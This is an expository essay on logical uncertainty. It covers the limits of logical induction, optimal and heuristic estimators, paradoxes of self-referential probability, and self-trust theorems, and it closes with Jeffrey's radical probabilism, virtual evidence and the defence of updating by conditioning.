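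The theorems do not guarantee that a logical inductor will respond to indirect evidence for a conjecture by any particular date, because the criterion does not require it to. Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on an example of such evidence, which concerned the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Morgan recalled that experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture and found evidence for other parts of that conjecture. The experts then came to believe the Poincaré conjecture too, although Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on it. A theory of logical uncertainty ought to help explain whether they were right.

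Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they never intended logical inductors for practical use. They compare their theory to Solomonoff's, which is also an ideal that nobody can run. Yet that theory's basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope engineers will be able to relate practical methods to logical induction in a similar way.

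This is a good answer to the charge that the algorithm is impractical, but only a partial answer to the objection about finite times. Solomonoff's prior has an error bound that applies from the first prediction. Its total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the length of that predictor's program. A billion nonsensical predictions could easily break this bound but would not violate the logical induction criterion.

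The algorithm itself limits the winnings of every trader on its list, which is closer to Solomonoff's bound. A stricter criterion could require such a limit, and long runs of nonsense would then violate it. But even this criterion would do little to constrain the price of a single conjecture. A trader who spends a dollar on a true sentence priced at 10 cents gains $9, well within the limit. Betting arguments can expose a bad policy for setting prices, but one outcome can't show that 10% was an unreasonable probability.

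### Optimal estimators

One way to get a firmer standard is to judge a method by its average error on a specified collection of questions. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, illustrates the idea with a car whose licence plate reads 7614829. A friend bets at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime, and a quick check shows that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That raises the probability that it is prime to about 22% by Kosoy's rounded arithmetic, which makes the bet worth taking. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.)

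The definition of an optimal estimator assumes a probability distribution over questions of each size k, such as one that picks a k-digit number at random. An estimator takes a question and returns a probability in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a lower mean squared error, apart from a difference that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k.

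Kosoy proves that such estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, and adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive properties gives an estimate of the chance that either holds. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimator for A among the questions where B holds, as long as B is not too rare.

Optimal estimators exist for every such problem if they may use a short hint that depends on k but not on the question, and the definition allows a somewhat larger error. The hint can be the best short program for questions of that size, although there may be no way to compute it. The estimator needs no hint if a program can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers. For example, someone can multiply two random primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in a 7. The answer may be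 hard to work out from the product, but whoever chose the primes knows it. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every short program on them and uses the one with the smallest error.

Kosoy's estimator and its rivals both run in polynomial time, whereas a logical inductor needs far more computing power than the traders it has to withstand. But Kosoy's theory covers a narrower range of questions. It excludes claims such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody can say in advance how long it would take to settle them. The guarantee is still asymptotic, so an optimal estimator could give absurd answers for every k up to a billion. It also concerns an average over many questions, so it does not show that 22% was the right probability for that particular plate.

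### Heuristic estimators

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu address single conjectures more directly in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They want a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a mathematical statement and a set of informal arguments about it, and returns a probability that reflects those arguments. Unlike a proof checker, it would give a best guess even without a proof.

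A heuristic estimator mainly works by treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If whether N is prime is independent of whether N + 2 is, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², or roughly 1 in 190 near a million. These probabilities add up to infinity over all N, so there should be infinitely many twin primes. Given this argument, the estimator should treat the twin prime conjecture as almost certain. It should revise that estimate only if another argument undermines the assumption of independence and suggests a different one.

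Such corrections are essential. The same calculation for N and N + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. A good estimator would have to drop its first answer as soon as it received that argument.

Mathematicians already reason this way. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam, who gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, and Terence Tao, who used the presumption of independence to support the ABC conjecture. It is harder to find one general method that weighs all such arguments correctly. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is still about how an estimator should behave. It compares the task to checking formal proofs, a problem computer scientists have already solved.

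A heuristic estimator would give a probability for a single conjecture based on the arguments available today, which logical induction does not do. But its designers first need a standard for judging whether that probability is reasonable. Logical induction already has such a standard, though it applies only in the long run. In September 2026, Levine offered logical induction as one answer to the question of how confident a program should be in a claim before it finds a proof.

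## Probabilities for claims about one's own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, just as they can describe the digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence φ stating that the market's price for φ on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, φ is true and a share is worth a dollar, but if the price is 60 cents, φ is false and a share is worth nothing.

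The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, guarantees that such sentences exist. If a property of sentences can be expressed in arithmetic, then there is a sentence G such that PA proves that G is true if and only if G has that property.

Let φ be a sentence provably equivalent to "P(φ) < 0.5", and suppose a coherent reasoner always knows its own probabilities exactly, so that whenever P(φ) = x, it is certain that P(φ) = x. If it gives φ a probability of 0.4, it is certain that this probability is below 0.5 and therefore certain of φ, so P(φ) should have been 1. If it gives φ a probability of 0.6, it is certain that φ is false, so P(φ) should have been 0. One of these arguments applies to every possible value of P(φ), so no coherent reasoner can know all its own probabilities exactly.

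Campbell-Moore (2015) argues in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that banning self-referential sentences to avoid the problem would also exclude harmless claims. For example, "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something" refers to all of Billy's probabilities at once, and a language that can express both this and arithmetic also contains the self-referential sentences that cause the problem. People can also refer to themselves by accident. A candidate for Prime Minister may announce that he puts little trust in anything the next Prime Minister says today, without knowing that he will win.

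The same structure can arise without odd sentences. In an example that Campbell-Moore's thesis *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) adapts from Greaves, Alice's boss will promote her if and only if she is less than 50% confident of being promoted, and Alice can't fake a lack of confidence. An embedded agent can easily be in Alice's position, because its beliefs affect the world it is trying to predict.

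Even a much weaker form of self-knowledge leads to a contradiction. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, study a formal system with the basic laws of probability and a rule that gives probability 1 to whatever the system proves. This system becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that anyone certain of a claim is certain of being certain of it. Let λ be the sentence "P(λ) is not 1". If P(λ) were 1, the reasoner would be certain that P(λ) = 1, and so certain that λ is false, which is impossible because the reasoner is also certain of λ. So P(λ) is not 1, which is what λ states. The system has therefore proved λ, and the rule gives P(λ) = 1, a contradiction.

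The last step works only if the principle is an axiom. A reasoner can in fact be certain of its certainties, as long as it does not treat this as a proven truth about itself.

### Accuracy to within a margin

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep almost all of this self-knowledge. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The theorem itself still holds, and no expressive language can define its own truth. But a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function if statements about that function only have to be accurate to within an arbitrarily small margin. For all rational numbers a and b, they require that

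if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.3, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.3.

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) applies this to the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reasoner assigned it 0.29, it would be certain that its probability was below 0.3, and so that the statement was true. If it assigned 0.31, it would be certain that the statement was false. Only 0.3 avoids a contradiction. The reasoner then thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is a tiny bit below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it isn't. Its probability is exactly 0.3, which makes the statement false, but the reasoner can never establish this.

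The proof that such probabilities exist resembles the argument behind MarketMaker. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains that each coherent assignment of probabilities corresponds to a set of coherent assignments that describe it correctly to within every margin. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's, shows that some assignment belongs to its own set. No algorithm could compute this assignment, because it is coherent relative to a theory that includes arithmetic.

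Yudkowsky hoped that the result would help with programs that rewrite themselves. A formal system can prove only weaker systems sound, so a program that required such a proof for each successor would have to give it a weaker system than its own. The 2013 result did not solve this problem. The follow-up *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* showed that a reasoner that meets the 2013 requirement must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and meets the requirement. The researchers had wanted the reasoner to start with a small probability for this claim and then condition on it, but conditioning on a claim with probability 0 would require dividing by zero.

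Another problem, which Campbell-Moore points out, is that for some property, the reasoner is certain that at least one number has it, yet for every n it is certain that none of the numbers from 0 to n do. This severely violates Gaifman's requirement for learning general laws.

### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore's alternative gives some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages. The first stage settles sentences that don't mention truth or probability, the next settles claims about the probabilities of those sentences, and so on until another stage would settle no more sentences.

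Suppose an agent gives equal weight to three possible worlds. At some stage, ψ is true in one world, false in another and not yet settled in the third. The probability of ψ is then between 1/3 and 2/3, so the claim that it is at least 0.3 is true, the claim that it is at least 0.7 is false, and the claim that it is at least 0.5 stays open. If the third world never settles ψ, the range remains 1/3 to 2/3. A sentence about its own probability can't be settled until it has already been settled, so if the process starts with nothing settled, the sentence's probability range stays at 0 to 1.

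This removes the conflict with self-knowledge. Campbell-Moore restates the principle as "if it is true that P(φ) is at least a, then the agent is certain that P(φ) is at least a", where "true" applies only to claims that the process settles, so the principle doesn't constrain claims that never get settled. But some ordinary laws of probability then fail. For example, if a sentence states that it is untrue, "this sentence is true or it isn't" does not get probability 1.

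Probability ranges suit a theory of which claims have a definite basis, but they are less useful to a reasoner who has to bet. A range from 0 to 1 doesn't help Alice decide whether to turn down another job. A logical inductor has to assign a single probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own beliefs.

### What a logical inductor knows about its own prices

The introspection theorem states what an inductor learns about its current prices. Take an efficiently computable list of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … and, for each day, an interval from a_n to b_n that a trader can calculate. Also choose a margin δ_n that shrinks towards zero, such as 1/n. The theorem concerns the price, on day n, of the claim "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n":

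- on days when P_n(φ_n) is inside the interval by more than δ_n, the price of the claim approaches $1;
- on days when P_n(φ_n) is outside the interval by more than δ_n, the price of the claim approaches $0.

For example, let φ_n be "the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi is a 7", and suppose the inductor gives it a probability of about 10%. The inductor learns to assign a probability close to 1 to "today's probability of φ_n is between 5% and 15%". The theorem doesn't guarantee this on days when the probability of φ_n is barely above 5%.

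The theorem holds because a trader's formula can use the current price of φ_n. The trader can buy the claim when that price is well inside the interval and sell it when the price is well outside, shrinking its orders to zero near the ends. The deductive process can eventually settle each bet by running the inductor's own program. If the inductor kept misjudging its prices, the trader would exploit it.

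For a rational number p between 0 and 1, let χ_n be the paradoxical sentence "the inductor's price for χ_n on day n is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price, P_n(χ_n), approaches p as n grows, a result they call paradox resistance.

Suppose p is 0.8. If the price kept falling to 79 cents or less, χ_n would be true on those days, and a trader could gain at least 21 cents each time by buying a share. If it kept rising to 81 cents or more, χ_n would be false on those days, and a trader could gain at least 81 cents each time by selling a share. The same argument works for margins smaller than one cent, so the price must approach 80 cents.

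Every price is a definite rational number, so on each day χ_n is either true or false. But a continuous trader must place almost the same order just below 80 cents as just above it, and no efficient trader can predict which side the price will fall on. Because a logical inductor is calibrated in the long run, the proportion of true sentences in the list must converge to 80% if it converges. The price is then slightly below 80 cents on about four days in five, and at or slightly above it on the rest. If a trader could efficiently pick out days when the price was more than 80% likely to be below 80 cents, it would buy on those days and push the price up.

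Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a situation in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you become confident that the claim will be true, you have reason to expect a high reading, which would make it false. If you become confident that it will be false, you have reason to expect a low reading, which would make it true. The only stable response is to keep your probability so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

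The uncertainty is temporary, because once day n is over, anyone with enough computing power can work out P_n(χ_n) and compare it with 0.8. The price of χ_n then moves towards $0 or $1. The reasoner of 2013, by contrast, stays unsure forever whether its probability is above or below 0.3.

A bettor who sees the exact price can still beat the inductor every time, like the jumping trader in Dawid's example. Campbell-Moore shows that such a bettor can beat any assignment of probabilities that covers such sentences, and suggests that agents should not bet according to their probabilities in these cases. The logical induction criterion excludes the bettor by requiring orders to vary continuously with the price. That requirement seems reasonable for a market, but it would not help Alice if her boss could measure her confidence exactly.

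### Trust in later prices

A reasoner that plans to think longer can expect to change its mind, but it should not expect the change to go in a particular direction, because expecting to be more confident tomorrow is already a reason to be more confident now.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to match its current price for a claim to the price it expects to assign later. Let f(n) be any day after day n, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ, that can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). On day n the inductor has an expected value for the later price P_f(n)(φ_n), which it works out from its prices for claims such as "the later price will be above 30 cents". By the theorem of no expected net update, the gap between this expected value and the current price, P_n(φ_n), shrinks to zero as n grows. If the inductor prices a claim about a digit of pi at 10 cents and expects to know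 the digit by day f(n), it assigns 10% probability to a later price of about $1 and 90% to a later price of about $0.

A reasoner can expect no net change in its probability for φ and still not trust its later beliefs. Suppose it gives φ probability 1/2 and is sure that it will soon compute whether φ is true and then believe the opposite of the result. Its expected later probability is still 1/2, even though it thinks its later self will be wrong whether or not φ is true.

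The reflection principle is meant to rule this out. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that rationality requires one's present probability for X, given that one's future probability for X will be y, to be y. Some objections to the principle involve drugs and other causes of bad judgement, but self-reference creates problems even for a reasoner whose mind is working perfectly.

Let φ_n state that the inductor's price for φ_n on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. Under the reflection principle, the present probability of φ_n, given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, should be 1/2. But φ_n is false if the later price is 50 cents or more, so its probability given such a price should be 0. The inductor learns this because PA can refute "φ_n is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" for every n, so the price of that conjunction approaches $0.

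The problem arises even when the principle is applied to a single moment, where it states that P(φ given that P(φ) = a) should be a. Van Fraassen thought this version uncontroversial, but Cieśliński and colleagues prove that it contradicts the basic laws of probability once the language contains liar sentences. They also show that under the version about future probabilities, a reasoner whose probabilities will not change can never be certain of this.

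The self-trust theorem keeps most of the principle by softening the condition. Instead of asking whether the later price is above p, it uses a weight w that is 0 when the later price is at or below p, rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ_n, and stays at 1 above that. The width δ_n can shrink towards zero as n grows. Let E_n be the inductor's expected value on day n, and count φ_n as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that, apart from an error that shrinks to zero,

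E_n(φ_n × w) ≥ p × E_n(w).

When E_n(w) is not too small, dividing both sides by it gives roughly the intended meaning, which is that conditional on its later price for φ_n being above 95 cents, the inductor gives φ_n a probability of at least about 95%. This holds even if its current unconditional probability for φ_n is low. A reasoner that expected to believe the opposite of the truth would violate the inequality, because it would expect φ_n to be false whenever w was positive.

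The theorem is also compatible with the liar sentence. Suppose p is 0.49 and the weight reaches 1 at 49.5 cents. The inductor expects the later price to be very close to 50 cents, so it expects w to be 1 whichever side of 50 cents the price falls on. The left side of the inequality is then about 0.5, the inductor's probability for φ_n, and the right side is about 0.49. If p is 0.5, φ_n is false whenever w is positive, so the left side is zero. The right side must then approach zero, so the inductor expects the later price to exceed 50 cents by at most a tiny fraction of δ_n. The inductor trusts its later price as a rough indication of the truth, but it would not adopt that price as its probability if it knew the exact figure.

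This trust covers only the later prices that the inductor's own algorithm produces. Like the other theorems, this one applies only in the long run.

### Consistency and halting

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor whose deductive process proves the theorems of PA therefore never receives a proof that PA is consistent. The probability it assigns to PA's consistency depends on how the claim is stated.

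For any particular number k, "no proof of a contradiction in PA has k or fewer symbols" is a theorem of PA, because there are only finitely many strings of that length to check. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor learns to assign the claim for k = f(n) a probability near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that tries a new method of finding a contradiction on each input. The inductor eventually predicts that the program will fail on later inputs, long before anyone could run it on them.

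The same holds for theories stronger than PA, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor comes to believe that no ZFC proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. A reasoner that presumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would match these results, but it would also trust an inconsistent theory until a contradiction turned up. By contrast, given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns by day n to assign a probability near 0 to "the nth theory is consistent", even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is enormously long.

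The inductor treats the unrestricted claim "PA is consistent" differently. PA can neither prove nor refute this sentence, so its limiting price lies strictly between $0 and $1, and the theorems do not guarantee that the price is high. Proofs in PA never rule out worlds with "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, ..., and in some of those worlds such a number encodes a proof of a contradiction. The inductor also has to keep some probability for these worlds so that someone can condition it on "PA is inconsistent", which is false but consistent with the axioms of PA.

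The consistency of PA is a special case of the halting problem, since a program that searches PA for a contradiction runs forever exactly if PA is consistent. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. But by provability induction, a logical inductor can learn that the programs on a list halt, for any efficiently computable list of programs that all halt. It can also learn that they run forever, for any such list that PA proves all run forever. If the programs run forever but PA can't prove it, the inductor learns only that the nth program won't halt within f(n) steps, where f is any computable function.

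None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem, because no algorithm can compute in advance how long a theorem's price will take to approach $1. While the price of "this program halts" is still 30 cents, the program may run forever or halt after a very long time.

The inductor does not escape Gödel's theorem either. As Garrabrant and colleagues concede, its confidence in the bounded claims concerns searches for a contradiction, not the consistency of PA as a whole. PA proves each of these claims, so Gödel's theorem never ruled out proving them, and the inductor's achievement is to become confident in them early.

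Self-trust comes closer to something that Gödel's theorem rules out. Suppose a deductive system could prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" for every φ. Since it can refute "1 = 2", it could conclude that it will never prove "1 = 2". It would then have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. A logical inductor's trust in its later high prices is similar but approximate. It makes the inductor nearly certain that its price for "1 = 2" on a specified later day f(n) will not be above 50 cents, but it gives no assurance about all later days at once.

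Gödel's limit still applies when probability replaces truth. Suppose a system with the basic laws of probability could prove that everything it proves has probability 1. It can already prove that 1 = 2 has probability 0, so it could also prove that it never proves 1 = 2. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself, even though it is true.

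## Jeffrey's radical probabilism and updating on uncertain evidence

The known algorithm for logical induction searches for new prices every day instead of conditioning its old ones on new proofs. Decades earlier, Richard Jeffrey had argued, mainly from examples about perception, that people can also change their beliefs rationally without conditioning. Demski's 2020 essay breaks down the view that Jeffrey opposed, on which conditioning is the only rational way to change one's mind, into five assumptions:

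- An agent has different beliefs at different times.
- At any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
- Every change of belief comes from an observation, meaning a proposition that the agent learns. Demski calls this empiricism.
- The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it has observed.
- When the agent observes A, its probabilities conditional on A stay the same. This is rigidity.

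The last two assumptions together imply conditioning. Once an agent is certain of A, its probability for X equals its probability for X given A, and by rigidity that conditional probability has not changed. Jeffrey points out in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that the reverse also holds. An agent's new beliefs come from conditioning its old ones on A only if it is now certain of A and the relevance of A to every other proposition has not changed. Empiricism then rules out any other kind of change in belief.

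Radical probabilism keeps the first two assumptions and drops the other three. An agent may still become certain of something and condition on it, but rationality doesn't require every change in belief to happen this way. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (Bradley, 2005) describes Jeffrey's view as also denying that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point.

### A cloth in candlelight

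The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that "If anything is to be probable then something must be certain" (quoted in Wikipedia). A claim is probable in light of some evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it needs further evidence, and Lewis thought the chain had to end in something certain. On this view, a person who is unsure what they saw should condition on something they are sure of, such as how it looked to them.

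Jeffrey replied with an example, which Yablo (2026) quotes in *Fine-Grained Evidence*. Someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and gets the impression that it is green, though it might be blue or, very improbably, violet. Looking changes their probabilities for green, blue and violet from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. They have not become certain of any colour, and they already knew that the cloth was one of the three. To reach the new probabilities by conditioning, they would need a proposition that captured exactly how the cloth looked, and Jeffrey doubted that they had one. The best they can do is report how looking changed their beliefs.

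Demski presents the dispute as a dialogue in which a defender of conditioning keeps looking for something the observer knows for certain. The defender suggests the light hitting the retina, then the activity of individual cells in the eye, then the signal the retina sends to the brain. Jeffrey's character answers that the observer has no detailed knowledge of the light or the cells, and that the signal is already a processed guess, which later stages of the brain process again. He sees no point at which a noisy signal becomes an observation known with certainty.

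A computer may have such a point, since its main program can doubt what a camera reports while taking it for granted that it received particular bits. One of Demski's readers made this argument. The Jeffrey character in the dialogue concedes that any system must turn its inputs into evidence somewhere, and denies only that the system has to represent those inputs as a special class of propositions. The candlelight example counts against Lewis's claim that nobody could have probabilities without certain evidence, but it doesn't show that every reasoner must do without such evidence.

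Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* describes another drawback of insisting on certainty. Once an agent has conditioned on E, it stays certain of E forever and can't condition on anything that contradicts E. If the observer conditioned on "the cloth is green" after one glance, no later look in daylight could change their mind.

### The Jeffrey update

Suppose an experience changes the probability of A to c. By the laws of probability, the new P(B) is the new probability of "A and B" plus the new probability of "B and not A". The first of these is c times the new P(B given A), and the second is 1 − c times the new P(B given not-A). If the update is rigid, both conditional probabilities have their old values, so

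new P(B) = c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not-A).

This is the Jeffrey update. When c is 1, it is the same as conditioning on A. With more than two possibilities, such as the three colours, the formula has one term for each.

In Weisberg's version of the candlelight case, the observer wants to know whether the cloth is their sock or their roommate's. Rigidity is plausible here because the look of the cloth is evidence about its colour but not about who owns socks of which colour. Suppose the probability that the sock is the observer's is 0.5 if it is green, 0.2 if it is blue and 0.1 if it is violet. With Jeffrey's probabilities for the colours, the overall probability that it is the observer's rises from 0.25 to 0.405.

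Yablo applies the same kind of averaging to memory, using an idea of Frank Ramsey's. A man dimly remembers falling off a horse on his fifth birthday, but he may only be remembering his fear of falling. He starts with a probability of 0.1 that he fell. That probability would rise to 1 if he were sure he was remembering a fall, and to 0.2 if he were sure he was remembering the fear. If he thinks it 55% likely that the memory is of a fall, his probability that he fell should be 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.64. If the memory gradually became clearer, a rule that responded only to certainty would leave the probability at 0.1 until the memory was perfectly clear, and then move it straight to 1.

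The formula doesn't determine what c should be. Jeffrey thought that perception causes c and that the observer cannot choose it. Weisberg objects that the rule is nearly vacuous without limits on its inputs. Someone who divides the possibilities finely enough, and picks a new probability for each, can turn almost any set of beliefs into any other.

### Why the order of updates matters

An agent that conditions on A and then on B ends up with the same beliefs as one that conditions on B first. Jeffrey updates can give different results in different orders, which according to Weisberg has been the most common complaint about them. In this example A and B tend to be true together, and the agent moves P(B) to 0.6 and then P(A) to 0.6:

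| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After moving P(B) to 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| After moving P(A) to 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.291 | 0.6 | 0.623 |

If the agent moves P(A) first, the result is the mirror image, with P(A) at about 0.623 and P(B) at 0.6.

Both steps set a probability to 0.6, but they differ in strength. Moving B from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds on B by 1.5. This also raises A to 0.56, so then moving A to 0.6 multiplies the odds on A by only about 1.18. Reversing the order makes the evidence for A the stronger of the two.

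Weisberg explains how Marc Lange defended Jeffrey. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a raven outside is black. A first glance lowers this to 10%, and a second raises it to 90%. Another person also starts at 50%, but their first glance raises the probability to 90% and their second lowers it to 10%. These two people haven't had the same experiences in a different order, because the first person's second glance multiplied the odds on black by 81, while neither of the second person's glances multiplied them by more than 9. Lange's reply seems right, and it means that you can't tell from a new probability alone how strong the evidence was.

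### Virtual evidence

Virtual evidence records that strength directly by specifying an update only by a likelihood ratio, with no proposition in the agent's model as the evidence. A ratio of 3:2 for B means that the experience is 1.5 times as probable if B is true as if B is false. The agent multiplies the probability of each possibility where B is true by 3, multiplies the others by 2, and then rescales them all to add up to 1.

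Suppose the agent in the table receives virtual evidence of 3:2 for B and then 3:2 for A. Together, the two updates multiply the probability of "A and B" by 9, "A only" and "B only" by 6, and "neither" by 4. After rescaling, the four probabilities are about 0.563, 0.094, 0.094 and 0.25, so P(A) and P(B) are both about 0.656. Updating on A first would give the same result, because the factors can be multiplied in any order.

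The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued for this method in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. One advantage is that a ratio separates what a witness adds from what people already believed. Suppose a neighbour phones to say she thinks she hears your burglar alarm, and you judge that she is four times as likely to call if the alarm is ringing as if it isn't. If the alarm had a 1% chance of ringing before the call, it now has a chance of about 4%. Converting the 4:1 ratio directly into a probability of 80% would ignore how rarely alarms ring.

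Ratios are also easier to combine. In an example of Demski's, a metallurgist judges that her test results on an artefact favour an earthly origin over an alien one by 4:1, and an anthropologist judges that its style favours an alien origin by 2:1. If their evidence is independent, together it favours an earthly origin by 2:1, so someone who started with odds of 3:1 on an earthly origin should move to 6:1. If they instead used Jeffrey updates to set the probability of an earthly origin to 80% and then to 33%, the anthropologist's number would replace the metallurgist's.

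The method depends on that judgement of independence, which Pearl thought easier to make in practice than a judgement about rigidity. In 1978 Hartry Field had in effect proposed attaching a fixed ratio to each kind of experience. Daniel Garber objected that repeating the same experience could then raise a probability without limit. Ten identical glances at a cloth, each given a ratio of 3:2, would raise even odds to about 58:1, although the later glances add almost nothing new. Someone using virtual evidence has to notice this and give the repeated glances a ratio close to 1:1.

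### When rigidity fails

Suppose a cloth is equally likely to be red or white, and the lamp above it has an independent 0.1 probability of being red. Under a red lamp, every cloth looks red. Under an ordinary lamp, a red cloth always looks red, and a white one looks red with probability 1/81. Conditioning on the cloth looking red raises the probability that it is red from 0.5 to 0.9. It also raises the probability that the lamp is red, given that the cloth is white, from 0.1 to 0.9, since a red lamp is by far the most likely reason for a white cloth to look red. If the observer then learns that the lamp is red, the probability that the cloth is red returns to 0.5, as it should.

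A Jeffrey update that moves "the cloth is red" to 0.9 gives the wrong answer when the observer later learns that the lamp is red. By rigidity, the probability of a red lamp stays at 0.1 whether the cloth is red or white, so the lamp remains irrelevant to the cloth's colour and learning that the lamp is red leaves the probability of a red cloth at 0.9. Virtual evidence of 9:1 for a red cloth fails in the same way, because it rescales all the white-cloth possibilities by the same factor. Applying virtual evidence to the four combinations of cloth and lamp avoids the mistake, but only if the observer thinks of the lamp before updating.

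Cases like this create a dilemma for Jeffrey's rule. David Christensen worried that the rule conflicts with holism, the view that the support an experience gives to a belief always depends on background assumptions, such as those about the lamp. Carl Wagner showed that Field's proposal is the only way to make the outcome independent of the order of experiences, but Field's ratios are fixed regardless of background assumptions. Weisberg concludes that Jeffrey's rule cannot satisfy holism and also make the outcome independent of order.

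Rigidity can also fail when the new information is about a conditional probability. In an example by Bas van Fraassen, Judy Benjamin parachutes into a field with four equal quadrants and has no idea which one she is in. Her base radios that if she is in the northern half, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the east. Her probability for east given north should rise from 1/2 to 3/4, so an update on north and south would not be rigid. She could make a Jeffrey update on all four quadrants, but she would need a new probability for each, and the message doesn't determine whether north should stay at 1/2. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern suggest that she condition on the base having sent this message. She then has to judge how likely the base was to send it if she were in each quadrant.

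### Certainty without rigidity

Jeffrey's observer lacks certainty, but Yablo argues that rigidity can fail even when someone becomes certain of the evidence. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and you learn that at least one coin landed heads. Conditioning on this gives a probability of 1/3 that both did. Yablo thinks the right answer depends on how you found out:

- If the coins land behind a curtain and a sign tells you only that it isn't true that neither landed heads, the answer is 1/3.
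- If you see the left-hand coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, the answer is 1/2, because the hidden coin is as likely to be heads as tails.
- If you catch two glimpses of a coin showing heads, possibly the same coin twice, the answer can be higher. It is 3/4 if each person's coin has a 75% chance of being one you saw.

In all three cases you become certain that at least one coin landed heads. In the last two, the probability of two heads given that fact has changed, so the update is not rigid.

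In Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, you assign a probability to each fact the observation might be showing you. You then average your old probabilities conditional on being shown each fact, weighted by how likely you think it is that you were shown it. With a single sighting, you are equally likely to be looking at Al's heads or Betty's. The probability of two heads is 1/2 in either case, so the average is 1/2. The calculation has the same form as a Jeffrey update, but the uncertain propositions are about the observation instead of the world outside it.

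Yablo also applies the rule to logically equivalent statements. A doctor tells you that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", which is true in exactly the same cases as "sprained". Suppose you had considered a sprain and a break independent, each with probability 1/2. Conditioning on "sprained" leaves the probability of a break at 1/2. Yablo thinks it should rise, because the doctor may have found signs of both. If the doctor is equally likely to have found signs of only a sprain or signs of both, it rises to 3/4.

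### Redescribing every update as conditioning

A defender of conditioning can answer that the agents in all these examples left out some of their evidence. You learned that your ankle is sprained, but also that the doctor chose those particular words. Perhaps the agents would all be conditioning in a model that included everything they learned.

A 1982 theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell lends this reply some support. Huttegger (2024) explains in *Superconditioning* that, by this theorem, any change of belief over finitely many possibilities matches conditioning on some proposition E in a larger model, unless the change gives positive probability to something that previously had probability 0.

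For the candlelit cloth, we can construct E by first dividing each colour's new probability by its old one, which gives 7/3 for green, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet. We then scale these numbers so that the largest is 1, and use them as the probability of E given each colour. E therefore has probability 1 if the cloth is green, 5/14 if it is blue and 3/56 if it is violet. Conditioning on E takes the old probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to exactly 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05.

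This construction uses the new probabilities to calculate how likely E was under each colour, so the observer could not have used it to decide what to believe on seeing the cloth. It also does not show that the observer had any opinion about E beforehand. Huttegger treats the added propositions as idealizations that the agent may be unable to grasp.

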